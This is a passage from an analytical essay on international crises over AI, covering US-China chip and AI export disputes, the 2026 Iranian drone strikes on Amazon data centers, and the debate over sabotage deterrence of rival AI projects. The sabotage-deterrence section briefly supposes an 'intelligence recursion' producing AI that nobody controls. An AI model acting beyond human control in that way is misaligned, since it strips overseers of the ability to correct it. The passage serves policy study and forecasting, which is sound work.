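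China published the draft 38 days after the accusation, but the timing alone does not show that it was a reply. The commerce ministry listed preventing misuse among the draft's aims and said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Publishing the draft did not cut off any vital supply to other countries. It matters more as a sign that both governments now claim the right to license AI technology, which gives each another measure to impose or withdraw in the next round of bargaining.

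### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division. Another drone came down near a third Amazon data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* leaves open whether that drone narrowly missed the data center or was aimed at something else.

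Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into zones with separate power and cooling, so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE region and one in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, and several large banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported disruptions.

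This kind of design assumes that failures are mostly independent. If three zones each had an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given period, at least two would fail together only about three times in 10,000. An attacker who targets several sites on the same morning removes that protection.

On 30 April Amazon expected repairs to its damaged Middle East cloud operations to take several more months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). On 15 September it announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones, and the Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Most customers had restored their operations elsewhere from backups. Amazon conceded that the damage "exceeded" what its services were designed to withstand (Tangermann, *Iran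 Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, 2026).

Iran attacked the Bahrain sites again in April and July. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which carried out the strikes, said more about them than anyone else did, so it helps to separate its claims from what others confirmed.

| Date (2026) | What Iran's forces claimed | What others confirmed |
|---|---|---|
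| 1 March | They attacked Amazon sites because of their military role | Amazon: drones struck two UAE sites directly and damaged one in Bahrain |
| 1 April | They targeted an Amazon facility in Bahrain | Bahrain's interior ministry: an Iranian strike started a fire at a company's site |
| 18 and 21 July | Cruise missiles destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain | Satellite images: damage at Askar; no comment from Amazon |
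| 24 July | They destroyed the "remnants" of the data center | Satellite images: damage at Zallaq |

Amazon quickly confirmed the March strikes, blaming drones on its status page by the evening of 2 March, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). In April the ministry did not name the company, and the report of damage to Amazon's operations came from the Financial Times, according to Republic Bharat's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes*.

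The July claims looked doubtful at first. When TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) appeared on 22 July, neither Amazon nor the American and Bahraini governments had commented, and Amazon's status page could not help confirm the claims because the region had already been down for months. The Guard then released satellite images of damage in the towns of Askar and Zallaq. According to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, Bloomberg compared them with lower-resolution images from a European satellite, which supported the claim.

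Some details are still uncertain. METIS's *Missile event in Bahrain on Tue 21st July 2026* (2026), an entry in a commercial database of attacks, lists the Askar site under Batelco, Bahrain's telecommunications company, so Amazon may have been a tenant there. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) dates the first attack on Bahrain to 30 April, but that is the date of an Amazon status update. A researcher coding the attack from that story alone would date it two months late, during a ceasefire, where it would look like a dangerous new escalation.

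### Why Iran hit them

Iran gave military reasons for the strikes, saying in March that Amazon hosted American military work in Bahrain and in July that it provided cloud services for American military intelligence. Amazon holds part of a Pentagon cloud contract worth $9 billion. But Iranian state television said that the Guard had struck the sites "to identify the role of these centres", which implies that the Guard did not know their role.

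The evidence that these particular sites were used for military work is weak. Just Security says that the Pentagon normally requires contractors to store its data in the United States or on its own bases, and that no public information shows any of the warring states using the sites. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that facilities in the United States hold the sensitive government workloads, but that some contractor data might have been affected. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, calls it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether Israel or the United States used the sites for military purposes.

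The evidence that Iran wanted to hit AI in particular is mostly circumstantial. Analysts interviewed by Fortune linked the strikes to AI's growing strategic role. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's servers, helped American forces identify targets in Iran. It also argues that Washington had aligned the Gulf's AI industry with the United States by making companies such as the UAE's G42 give up Chinese technology in return for American chips. Iran later listed G42 as a target. Just Security adds that if American forces did use the Gulf sites, they more likely used them to run AI than to store data, because AI for urgent decisions works better close to the fighting.

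All of this explains why Iran might have seen the data centers as hostile, but the fact that Claude runs on some Amazon servers does not show that it was running in the buildings that burned. The clearest sign of Iran's interest in AI as such is its threat in April to annihilate Stargate UAE, a planned AI data center in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Nvidia are backing.

The overall pattern of attacks best fits an attempt to apply economic pressure. ACLED, an organization that records political violence, counted 172 attacks by Iran and its allies on non-military infrastructure in six Gulf states between 28 February and 30 July in *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026). Energy sites accounted for 48 percent of the attacks, and airports and ports for 27 percent. A category that combines data centers with factories, financial centers and high-rise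 buildings accounted for 19 percent.

These 172 were about 18 percent of all Iranian attacks on land in those states, so there were roughly 950 in total. The table above lists about seven attacks on data centers, less than 1 percent of that total. If Iran had thought that computing power was decisive, it would probably have used more drones against data centers.

RUSI's explanation is that such strikes damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place for foreign investment, and that hitting an American technology company may also hurt the American stock market. Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* suggests that Iran may have been punishing the UAE for its ties with the United States. There is some evidence that the pressure worked, since by September the UAE was revising its plans for AI data centers, according to a Reuters report that Tangermann cites.

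The July strikes are harder to explain this way, because the Bahrain region was already offline and further damage made little difference. TechSpot reports that Iran called the 21 July attack retaliation for an American strike on its unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. By then, Amazon's sites were perhaps a convenient symbol of the United States within easy range.

### How the other side responded

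Both sides attacked data centers. On 11 March a strike hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary records for the Revolutionary Guard and the army, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. The strike interrupted military pay. Noon Post cites a Bloomberg report that the United States and Israel hit two data centers in Tehran in the first weeks of the war. Also on 11 March, a news outlet close to the Guard named 29 offices and facilities of American technology companies as legitimate targets.

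CNN presents the American attack as a response to Iran's. The order of events is consistent with this, but the army's payroll database would have been an attractive target anyway, and Iran was already under heavy bombing.

The United States has no declared policy on attacks against its companies' data centers. CSIS's article proposes one, under which Washington would treat an attack on critical American companies as an attack on the country and answer the first test of the policy with "decisive force". If the government adopted this policy, low-cost drone strikes like those of 2026 would carry a much greater risk of war if they happened in peacetime. That risk is meant to deter attacks, but it could lead to war if deterrence failed.

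The states that hosted the data centers took different approaches to Iran. According to ACLED, the UAE restored flights and trade with Iran after an initial confrontation, and ACLED recorded no Iranian attacks on the UAE's non-military infrastructure from 17 June to the end of July. Bahrain and Kuwait stayed hostile and attacked Iran in early July. Bahrain then suffered seven more attacks on its non-military infrastructure, which may include the three strikes on data centers.

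### Coding the episodes

The Gulf strikes did not start a crisis in the ICB's sense. Iran launched hundreds of missiles and drones at its neighbours on 28 February, and according to Just Security, this bombardment began an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain. Both countries' crises were therefore already a day old when the Amazon sites burned. The strikes also do not meet the ICB's test for a new crisis in wartime, because failed banking apps and lost files did not change the military balance.

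The conditions in the table are the ICB's three: threat, deadline and expected hostilities.

| Episode | Opening act | Main stake | Highest violence | Conditions met | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls and China's replies, from October 2022 | Economic | Advanced chips | None | Threat only | Ordinary dispute |
| Rare earths, April–November 2025 | Economic | Tariffs, minerals and chips | None | Threat and deadline | Near crisis |
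| Nexperia, September–November 2025 | Political | Control of a chipmaker | None | Threat and deadline | Near crisis |
| US accusation of distillation, September 2026 | Verbal | AI models | None | Threat only | Ordinary dispute |
| China's draft AI export controls, October 2026 | Economic | AI technology | None | None clearly | Ordinary dispute |
| Iran's strikes on Amazon sites, March–July 2026 | Violent | The Iran war | Full-scale war, already under way | All three, before the strikes | Part of an existing war |
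| Strikes on data centers in Tehran, March 2026 | Violent | The Iran war | Full-scale war, already under way | All three, before the strikes | Part of an existing war |
| Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers, October 2026 | Violent | The war in Ukraine, with Russia's AI as an apparent target | Full-scale war, already under way | All three, before the strikes | Part of an existing war |

Several of these codings are debatable. An American official who regards distillation as the main way China is catching up might see it as a much more serious threat than a trade lawyer would. One could also count the chip controls, the rare-earth controls and the Nexperia affair as a single dispute, since the same meeting settled much of the last two.

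None of the five peacetime disputes became a crisis. With so few cases, the rate at which such disputes become crises could plausibly be as high as 43 percent, and the five are not independent because China was a party to all of them. The little over four years without a crisis over chips or AI models is also weak evidence, since it is compatible with a constant risk of up to about 51 percent a year. The older record of trade disputes is a better reason to think the true risk is far lower.

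The three wartime episodes provide even less evidence about whether an attack on a data center would start a war. In each, the war had already begun, so fighting would have continued whatever the attackers had hit. Answering that question would take peacetime attacks on data centers, and none have been recorded so far.

Even the victims' responses are hard to interpret. The UAE lost two data centers and later reconciled with Iran, but this may not show that governments can tolerate such a loss. By 8 April the UAE had also suffered 47 attacks on non-military infrastructure, including gas plants, ports and an airport, and nobody can say how it would have reacted to the loss of the data centers alone. In peacetime a strike on a data center would stand out, and the government would face pressure to retaliate, but it would also risk ending the peace by doing so. The wartime cases could therefore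 lead a forecaster to overestimate or underestimate the chance of retaliation.

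## What carries over to crises over AI

No dispute over chips or AI models has yet become a crisis, so forecasters have to rely on past crises over other things, and some of the findings will apply poorly to AI. Studies of arms races, for example, mostly measure military budgets, while much of the money going into AI comes from companies that hope to sell it.

### A test for transfer

A pattern from past crises, such as "territorial disputes escalate more often", carries over to crises over AI if the mechanism that produces it is present in them and forecasters can measure the relevant feature. If disputes over land are dangerous because land is hard to divide, the pattern should also hold for disputes over anything else that is hard to divide, but not for disputes over things that two sides can easily share. The feature must be measurable because forecasters can't adjust a forecast for something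 they can't detect, such as a government's private fear of a rival's AI, even though that fear may well make war more likely.

Many regularities pass this test only in part. A forecaster can then make one forecast with the regularity and one without, and average them. Suppose a feature had a likelihood ratio of 3 in past cases, the starting estimate is 20 percent, and there is an even chance that the regularity carries over. The forecast is 43 percent with the regularity and 20 percent without it, and the average is about 31 percent.

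| Feature | Is the mechanism present? | Can a forecaster measure it? | Verdict | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of trigger | Yes | Yes, unless the opening act is secret | Yes | Governments answering cyberattacks with force |
| Threat to a state's existence | Only if leaders think an AI lead would be decisive | Poorly | Partly | Leaders taking costly steps because of that belief |
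| Territory | Over Taiwan, but not over models or chip sales | Yes | Partly | Advanced chip-making moving out of Taiwan |
| Rivalry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agreed routines for handling AI incidents |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, while both sides can retaliate | Arsenals yes, leaders' confidence in them no | Partly | Signs that AI can find and disable hidden weapons |
| Arms race | In part | No | No | Government AI projects with known budgets |
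| Covert action | For quiet sabotage only | Poorly | Partly | Deaths, or a public accusation |

### Triggers, stakes and territory

The type of trigger should matter in AI-related crises for the same reasons as in others. A violent trigger kills people or destroys something valuable, which makes it hard for the victim's leaders to do nothing, whatever the target was used for. A forecaster can reasonably start from the rate for violent triggers after a peacetime missile strike on a data center, but the much lower rate for verbal, political and economic triggers is a better starting point after a ban on chip sales.

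Hacking is harder to classify. A cyberattack that ruins a rival's AI training run destroys something, but it kills nobody and may leave no visible damage. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. In practice, victims of cyber operations have reacted far more mildly, so the lower rate is the better guide until a government responds to one with force.

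Crises over a state's existence escalated much more often than others, probably because leaders who expect to lose everything accept more risk. That would apply to AI if leaders believed a rival's lead would be decisive and permanent. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises on how the American government should respond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Participants who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

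Most leaders do not seem to hold this belief yet. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese officials see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden, profound disadvantage. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there.

Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of whether this has changed than speeches, because leaders can talk about national survival without giving anything up. A government that moved its data centers underground or put forces on alert after news from a foreign laboratory would be acting on the belief that its survival was at stake. A government that sells its rival better chips for a share of the revenue probably does not believe this. Even if governments did act on the belief, the historical rate for existential crises would be too high a starting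 point, because in some of those crises foreign troops were already advancing.

The higher escalation rate for territorial disputes applies to Taiwan, because China's claim to the island is older than the chip industry and doesn't depend on it. Sovereignty over an island is about as hard to divide as anything states fight over. That rate should not apply to disputes over chip sales or AI models, because access to chips is easy to divide. Governments can license some sales and refuse others, cap the performance of the chips sold, or take a share of the revenue, and the United States has done all three.

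An invader could not count on using Taiwan's chip plants as Japan used the oil fields it seized in 1941–42. The plants depend on machines, materials and engineers from several countries, and would probably stop working if these stopped coming. They matter more because of the chips that everyone else would lose. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want the United States to make more AI chips at home, since an invasion could cut off its supply. A war over Taiwan would then do less harm to the United States, but the country might also be less willing to defend the island, so the effect on the chance of an invasion is unclear.

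### Rivalry, weapons and secrecy

Rivalry clearly carries over to crises over AI. The United States and China have a long record of hostile acts, which anyone can count, and the distrust behind it affects how each interprets the other's AI projects. If the reference class already consists of crises between rivals, however, the base rate includes the effect of rivalry, and a forecaster should not count it again.

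The finding that old rivals may settle into a routine short of war is less likely to carry over. Chinese and American ships and aircraft have met at sea for decades, so both sides know roughly what to expect. They have no such experience with an intrusion into a laboratory or a fire at a data center.

Nuclear weapons are the feature experts disagree about most. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not undo the effects of nuclear weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of the United States', yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and economic growth from AGI, however large, would not change that.

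An AGI-armed state could escape this vulnerability in two ways, and Fearon doubts both. It could try to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, but thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The rival could make this harder by using decoys or by choosing its moves at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict. The state could also try to build a perfect defence against missiles, but a rival would then have reason to smuggle small nuclear devices into the country or release them from submarines near its ports.

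Fearon's argument about hardware is strong because the countermeasures are simple compared with the capabilities needed to defeat them. But it is about what AGI could do, and leaders act on what they believe it could do. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack first even if such a strike were technically impossible. The verdict is also only "partly" because too few crises have occurred between nuclear-armed states to show how much to lower the estimate.

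The link between arms races and war does not carry over to AI spending, because it depends on each side seeing the other's weapons as hostile. A company that builds a data center to run a chatbot is not arming against anyone, though an army could use the same data center. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, say that the civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. A measure of AI investment would therefore mix military preparation with ordinary commerce, and a forecaster has no likelihood ratio for that mixture.

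Government projects would be easier to measure. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. If the US and China both funded such programmes, researchers could track the budgets as they track military spending, but they would still have no past cases to compare them with. The old ratio of 2 to 3 still applies to the two countries' buildup of missiles and ships.

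Covert action has rarely led to war, partly because a victim can ignore what the public does not know about. This could hold for an AI developer whose training run performed badly for no clear reason, since the developer might blame its own software. It would not hold for a blackout at a commercial data center that banks depend on. The record of covert action is also incomplete, because outsiders see only the operations that somebody discovers or admits. If half of all covert operations stay secret and none of those leads to a war, the true rate of escalation is half the observed one.

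### Sabotage deterrence and its ladder

The main model of how a crisis over AI might unfold, the sabotage deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is itself a ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja restate the reasoning:

- A state that alone had superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, and perhaps neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces.
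- Rivals could not rely on its promises not to use them.
- The likeliest route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming.
- A recursion might also produce AI that nobody controls, which would alarm even the state's allies.
- Rivals can do something about it, because the largest AI projects need enormous data centers that give off too much heat to hide easily underground. In 2025 most laboratories were also badly protected against spies.

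Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible acts of sabotage by severity. Most of these acts have counterparts in past disputes.

| Step | Example | Nearest past cases | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Stealing details of a rival's AI project | Most cyber operations between rivals | Seldom any use of force |
| Covert sabotage | Hackers or insiders spoiling a training run | Stuxnet | No open military response |
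| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a data center's cooling or power supply | A few dozen destructive cyber operations | Seldom any use of force, but most did little damage |
| Physical attack | Missile strikes on one or many data centers | Peacetime raids on nuclear programmes | War in two of six cases, none against a nuclear-armed target |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on targets unrelated to AI | Wars | Not applicable |

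Danger increases most between the third and fourth steps, when the attacker switches from cyberattacks to explosives. The lower steps are already so common that they will probably happen whether or not any government adopts sabotage deterrence.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) adds that a government might hire criminals to cut a data center's cables, assassinate leading researchers, or detonate a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across a continent. Delaney ranks assassinations below missile strikes in severity, but Israel killed nuclear scientists and bombed nuclear sites on the same morning in 2025. Like Kahn's ladder, Delaney's ranking reflects the severity of the acts better than the order in which governments use them.

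Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is named after Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but it threatens to sabotage an AI project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and argue that it can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. They wrote this in September 2025. Five months later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and set off a regional war, so the precedent now counts against the claim that such action is stabilizing.

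Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the arrangement to stay stable by itself. They want rivals to discuss which projects they would consider threatening, agree on ways to inspect each other's data centers, and build the largest ones far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

### Can a threat of sabotage hold back a race?

A simple game theory model shows what the threat has to achieve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe the choice as its advocates see it. If both states hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, but both do better if neither races than if both do, so the situation is a prisoner's dilemma.

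Suppose sabotage ruins a lone racer's project half the time and leaves the racer with a payoff of 1. Suppose also that when both states race, they sabotage each other equally and the payoffs stay the same.

| The state's choice | Payoff if its rival holds back | Payoff if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, without the threat of sabotage | 4 | 2 |
| Race, with a 50 percent chance of sabotage | 2.5 | 2 |

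Holding back is now the better choice if the rival also holds back. With these numbers, the threat works if sabotage succeeds more than a third of the time, but the exact fraction isn't meaningful because only the ranking of the original payoffs is. Racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, so each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states that can race or pause. It cites earlier work arguing that the race is a trust dilemma even without sabotage, because racing raises the risk of a great-power war and of losing control of the AI. If that work is right, governments may need reassurance about each other more than threats.

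*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In a nuclear standoff, each side survives by waiting. In a race to AGI, a state that waits does nothing to stop its rival from causing a disaster, so in this model even the prospect of a terrible disaster does not make racing less attractive. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, which is worth attempting only if the gain from success exceeds

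*V** = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance of disarming the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if that fails, and *I* is the cost of the strike itself.

The same formula fits an act of sabotage against a nuclear power if *π* stands for the chance that the target does not retaliate. If we leave out *I*, a hack with a 90 percent chance of going unanswered is worthwhile if the gain is at least about a ninth of the damage that retaliation would do. A missile strike with only a 50 percent chance is worthwhile if the gain is at least equal to that damage. Fear of retaliation would therefore restrain a state considering bombing a data center much more than one considering hacking it, which matches the past behaviour of governments fairly well. It also means that threats of the mildest sabotage are the most believable.

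### Can rivals tell when a project becomes dangerous?

A state that threatens to sabotage dangerous AI projects must be able to recognize them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues assume. Spies can count chips and data centers, but a new algorithm may matter as much and is harder to detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model developed at a much lower cost than comparable American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

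A government might lose its independence if it missed a real bid for dominance, or start an unnecessary war if it mistook an ordinary project for one. For example, American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing to build superintelligence.

False alarms would probably outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that a rival is making a real bid for dominance. Intelligence agencies notice 90 percent of real bids, but also raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the years without one. About 15 percent of their alarms would be real.

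Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without sabotage deterrence. They add that a recursion would take months or years by most projections, and that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. They are right that poor visibility is dangerous either way, but a government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects has an additional reason to act on whatever it thinks it sees.

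The nuclear record supports the critics. Uranium enrichment needs special equipment, and inspectors know what to look for, yet the United States missed some of Iraq's nuclear sites, and official estimates of the damage to Iran's programme in 2025 varied widely. There is little reason to expect better estimates of a rival's progress in software.

Even with perfect information, a state would have to decide where to draw the line. This is the main objection to MAIM from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says that fully automated AI research is almost the last possible moment to react. Drawing the line earlier is no easier, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is also better at AI research, and developers cannot predict how good it will be. A rival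 could also advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, which critics call salami slicing.

MIRI also finds the argument by Hendrycks and colleagues circular. They expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs inspections to tell when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that Russia would probably fly its aircraft more boldly near NATO countries if it knew that nobody would ever shoot at them.

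The power grid is weak evidence because nobody knows whether any state would otherwise have attacked it. Past crises suggest that vague limits can work once two states have tested them, as China and India have along their border. But China and India had decades to learn what the other would tolerate, and rivals over AI have not had that time.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that, if talks fail, a first act of sabotage can show the other side which actions the saboteur will not tolerate. That is plausible if the victim understands the sabotage as a warning. But defenders in past crises tended to match their challengers, so the victim would usually respond with sabotage of its own.

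### Would sabotage delay anything?

An attack that delays a rival by two weeks is no deterrent. MIRI notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and go back to the last good copy. Even Stuxnet, the best-known cyber attack on machinery, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a similar attack disabled 11 percent of the chips in a 100-day training run, and speed were proportional to the number of chips, the run would take about 112 days.

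The Stuxnet comparison may overstate what an attacker could achieve, since the chips may differ in type and belong to several companies. MIRI also describes two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly.

Missiles would do more damage, but they would have to hit many targets. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild its data centers or spread its training over several sites.

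A more basic objection is that a state may gain nothing by giving in to the threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an early RAND critique, argue that a state loses the same thing whether it halts its project or has it sabotaged. In the payoffs above, sabotage would then leave a lone racer with 3 instead of 1, and racing alone would never leave a state worse off than holding back, however reliable the sabotage was.

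Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage deterrence is useful even if it does not stop a determined state. Such a state would have to spend money on protecting its data centers instead of on research, and it might avoid the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, if those were most likely to provoke an attack. They also think that powerful states could block the supply chains for AI chips for months or years. One defender of the proposal, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that stealing a rival's model is a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries.

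The last suggestion, theft, fits the record better than the others. Theft resembles espionage, which rarely leads to fighting, and it could do more than an air strike to prevent one state from pulling far ahead. It is uncertain how long physical attacks on nuclear programmes delayed them.

The strikes on Amazon's data centers in 2026 disabled sites for more than half a year, longer than it takes to retrain most models, but most customers restored their operations elsewhere. An attack on a single site is therefore likely to matter only if the rival has little spare computing power.

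### Would a strike start a war?

Wildeford and Delaney think the threat of sabotage might fail because the target can deter the saboteur. China's leaders might accept some risk of American dominance through AI rather than risk nuclear war. MIRI adds that if sabotage only delays AI projects, a state will have to threaten other things as well for its threat to be taken seriously. Theorists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an action unlikely to succeed, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens other harm in response and usually escalates a crisis more.

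*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI. It rates the risk of war as high in a world that relies on sabotage, medium under the existing light-touch approach, and low under an agreed international halt. Barnett and Scher work for MIRI, which favours the halt. They also observe that relying on sabotage requires security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival states to see what is going on and interfere.

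Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would be tempted to attack each other's projects anyway, and that an agreed escalation ladder would at least give both sides warnings and chances to back down. They consider a race between hidden, heavily protected projects more dangerous because it would invite panic. Hendrycks and colleagues regard missile strikes on data centers as a last resort that states will probably not need.

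Warnings may not come in order in a crisis over AI, since nearly half of past crises began with violence. Pressure on Iran did appear to escalate in steps, from sanctions to Stuxnet to air strikes. Iran backed down partway through by accepting limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, but the United States later left that agreement, which shows that the side making the threats can also end a settlement.

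The record better supports the critics' other claim, that a nuclear-armed target can deter an attack. No government known to have seriously considered a peacetime raid on a nuclear-armed state went ahead with it. Nuclear deterrence therefore makes it unlikely that a war would begin with missile strikes on American or Chinese data centers, but it also makes the threat behind sabotage deterrence hard to believe.

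Delaney puts numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- There is about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If so, there is about a 60 percent chance that China will delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage.
- If it does, there is about a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down.

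Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance of the outcome that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The same numbers imply about a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down. Not all of these cases would lead to war, because the United States might absorb the damage and carry on.

Delaney's second estimate looks high. The kinds of sabotage that governments often use, such as hacking, have seldom delayed anything by six months, and the kinds that might are ones governments have avoided using against nuclear powers. Lowering the estimate to 30 percent would halve both results, to about 13 and 8 percent.

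### Will AI crises be more dangerous than past ones?

The main reason to expect more danger is that AI could shift power unusually fast. Ordinary power shifts were weak predictors of past crises, but no past case involved a rival that might gain a lasting advantage within a year. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing its rivals' models or disrupting their projects.

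Leaders might also have very little time. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each government fears that the other is about to attack its AI projects and concludes that it should attack first. Cold War leaders also feared surprise attack, but submarines that could survive a first strike gave them a reason to wait. A government with only weeks to stop a rival's recursive AI self-improvement would be in a position closer to Japan's in 1941, when waiting meant growing weaker.

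Experts disagree on whether a slower race would be safer. In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far a rival has got, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that speed is the problem, because companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety and security. Past crises offer some support for both views, since both uncertainty about the other side's strength and deadlines can lead to war.

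The argument that AI crises would be less dangerous starts with doubt that power will shift suddenly. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields well before others. Discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still take time to build. If that is right, no single moment would justify an attack. Rapid progress in AI research would not by itself disprove this view, because the risk of war depends on how quickly research becomes usable military power.

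Reassurance might also help. Patell and Guest argue that making rivals more confident that the United States would not trample them might be enough to avert a preventive war. Delaney doubts that promises could bind a state once it is dominant, but suggests a possible exception, in which the United States builds AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block attempts to create AI systems without this restriction.

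AI assets are also easier to spread out and replace than a reactor. A developer can copy a trained model to many places and rent or build new computing capacity. An attacker has less reason to strike a capability it cannot destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States deter attacks by making its AI industry more resilient.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, because they want AI projects to stay vulnerable. The nuclear record suggests that either approach could be right at different times. The risk of attack grew as a state approached a nuclear weapon and fell sharply once it had one. An AI industry might likewise be safe once its protections were complete, but a rival that saw them being built might attack before they were finished.

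The least doubtful claim is that war would be unlikely in absolute terms. Burdette and Demelash reach that conclusion in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, after considering the variables that create pressure for a preventive attack. A retitled version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, finds that the odds of an attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect whoever gets it first to keep them.

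Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Most discussion of sabotage deterrence assumes the reverse, with China attacking because the United States is ahead. The nuclear record fits their finding. In all six peacetime raids on nuclear programmes, the attackers had nuclear weapons and the target had none, though Israel has never confirmed its arsenal. A forecaster who asks only whether the lagging state will attack the leader would miss the kind of attack that governments have carried out.

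## A worked forecast and the record of forecasters

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are a natural test case for these base rates. Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that an AI-related crisis between them begins without violence in 2027 and then escalates to serious clashes or full-scale war. The crisis must begin in 2027, but the fighting can start later, because the ICB escalation rates have no time limit. The forecast is the chance that such a crisis begins, multiplied by the chance that it then escalates.

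### The chance that a crisis begins

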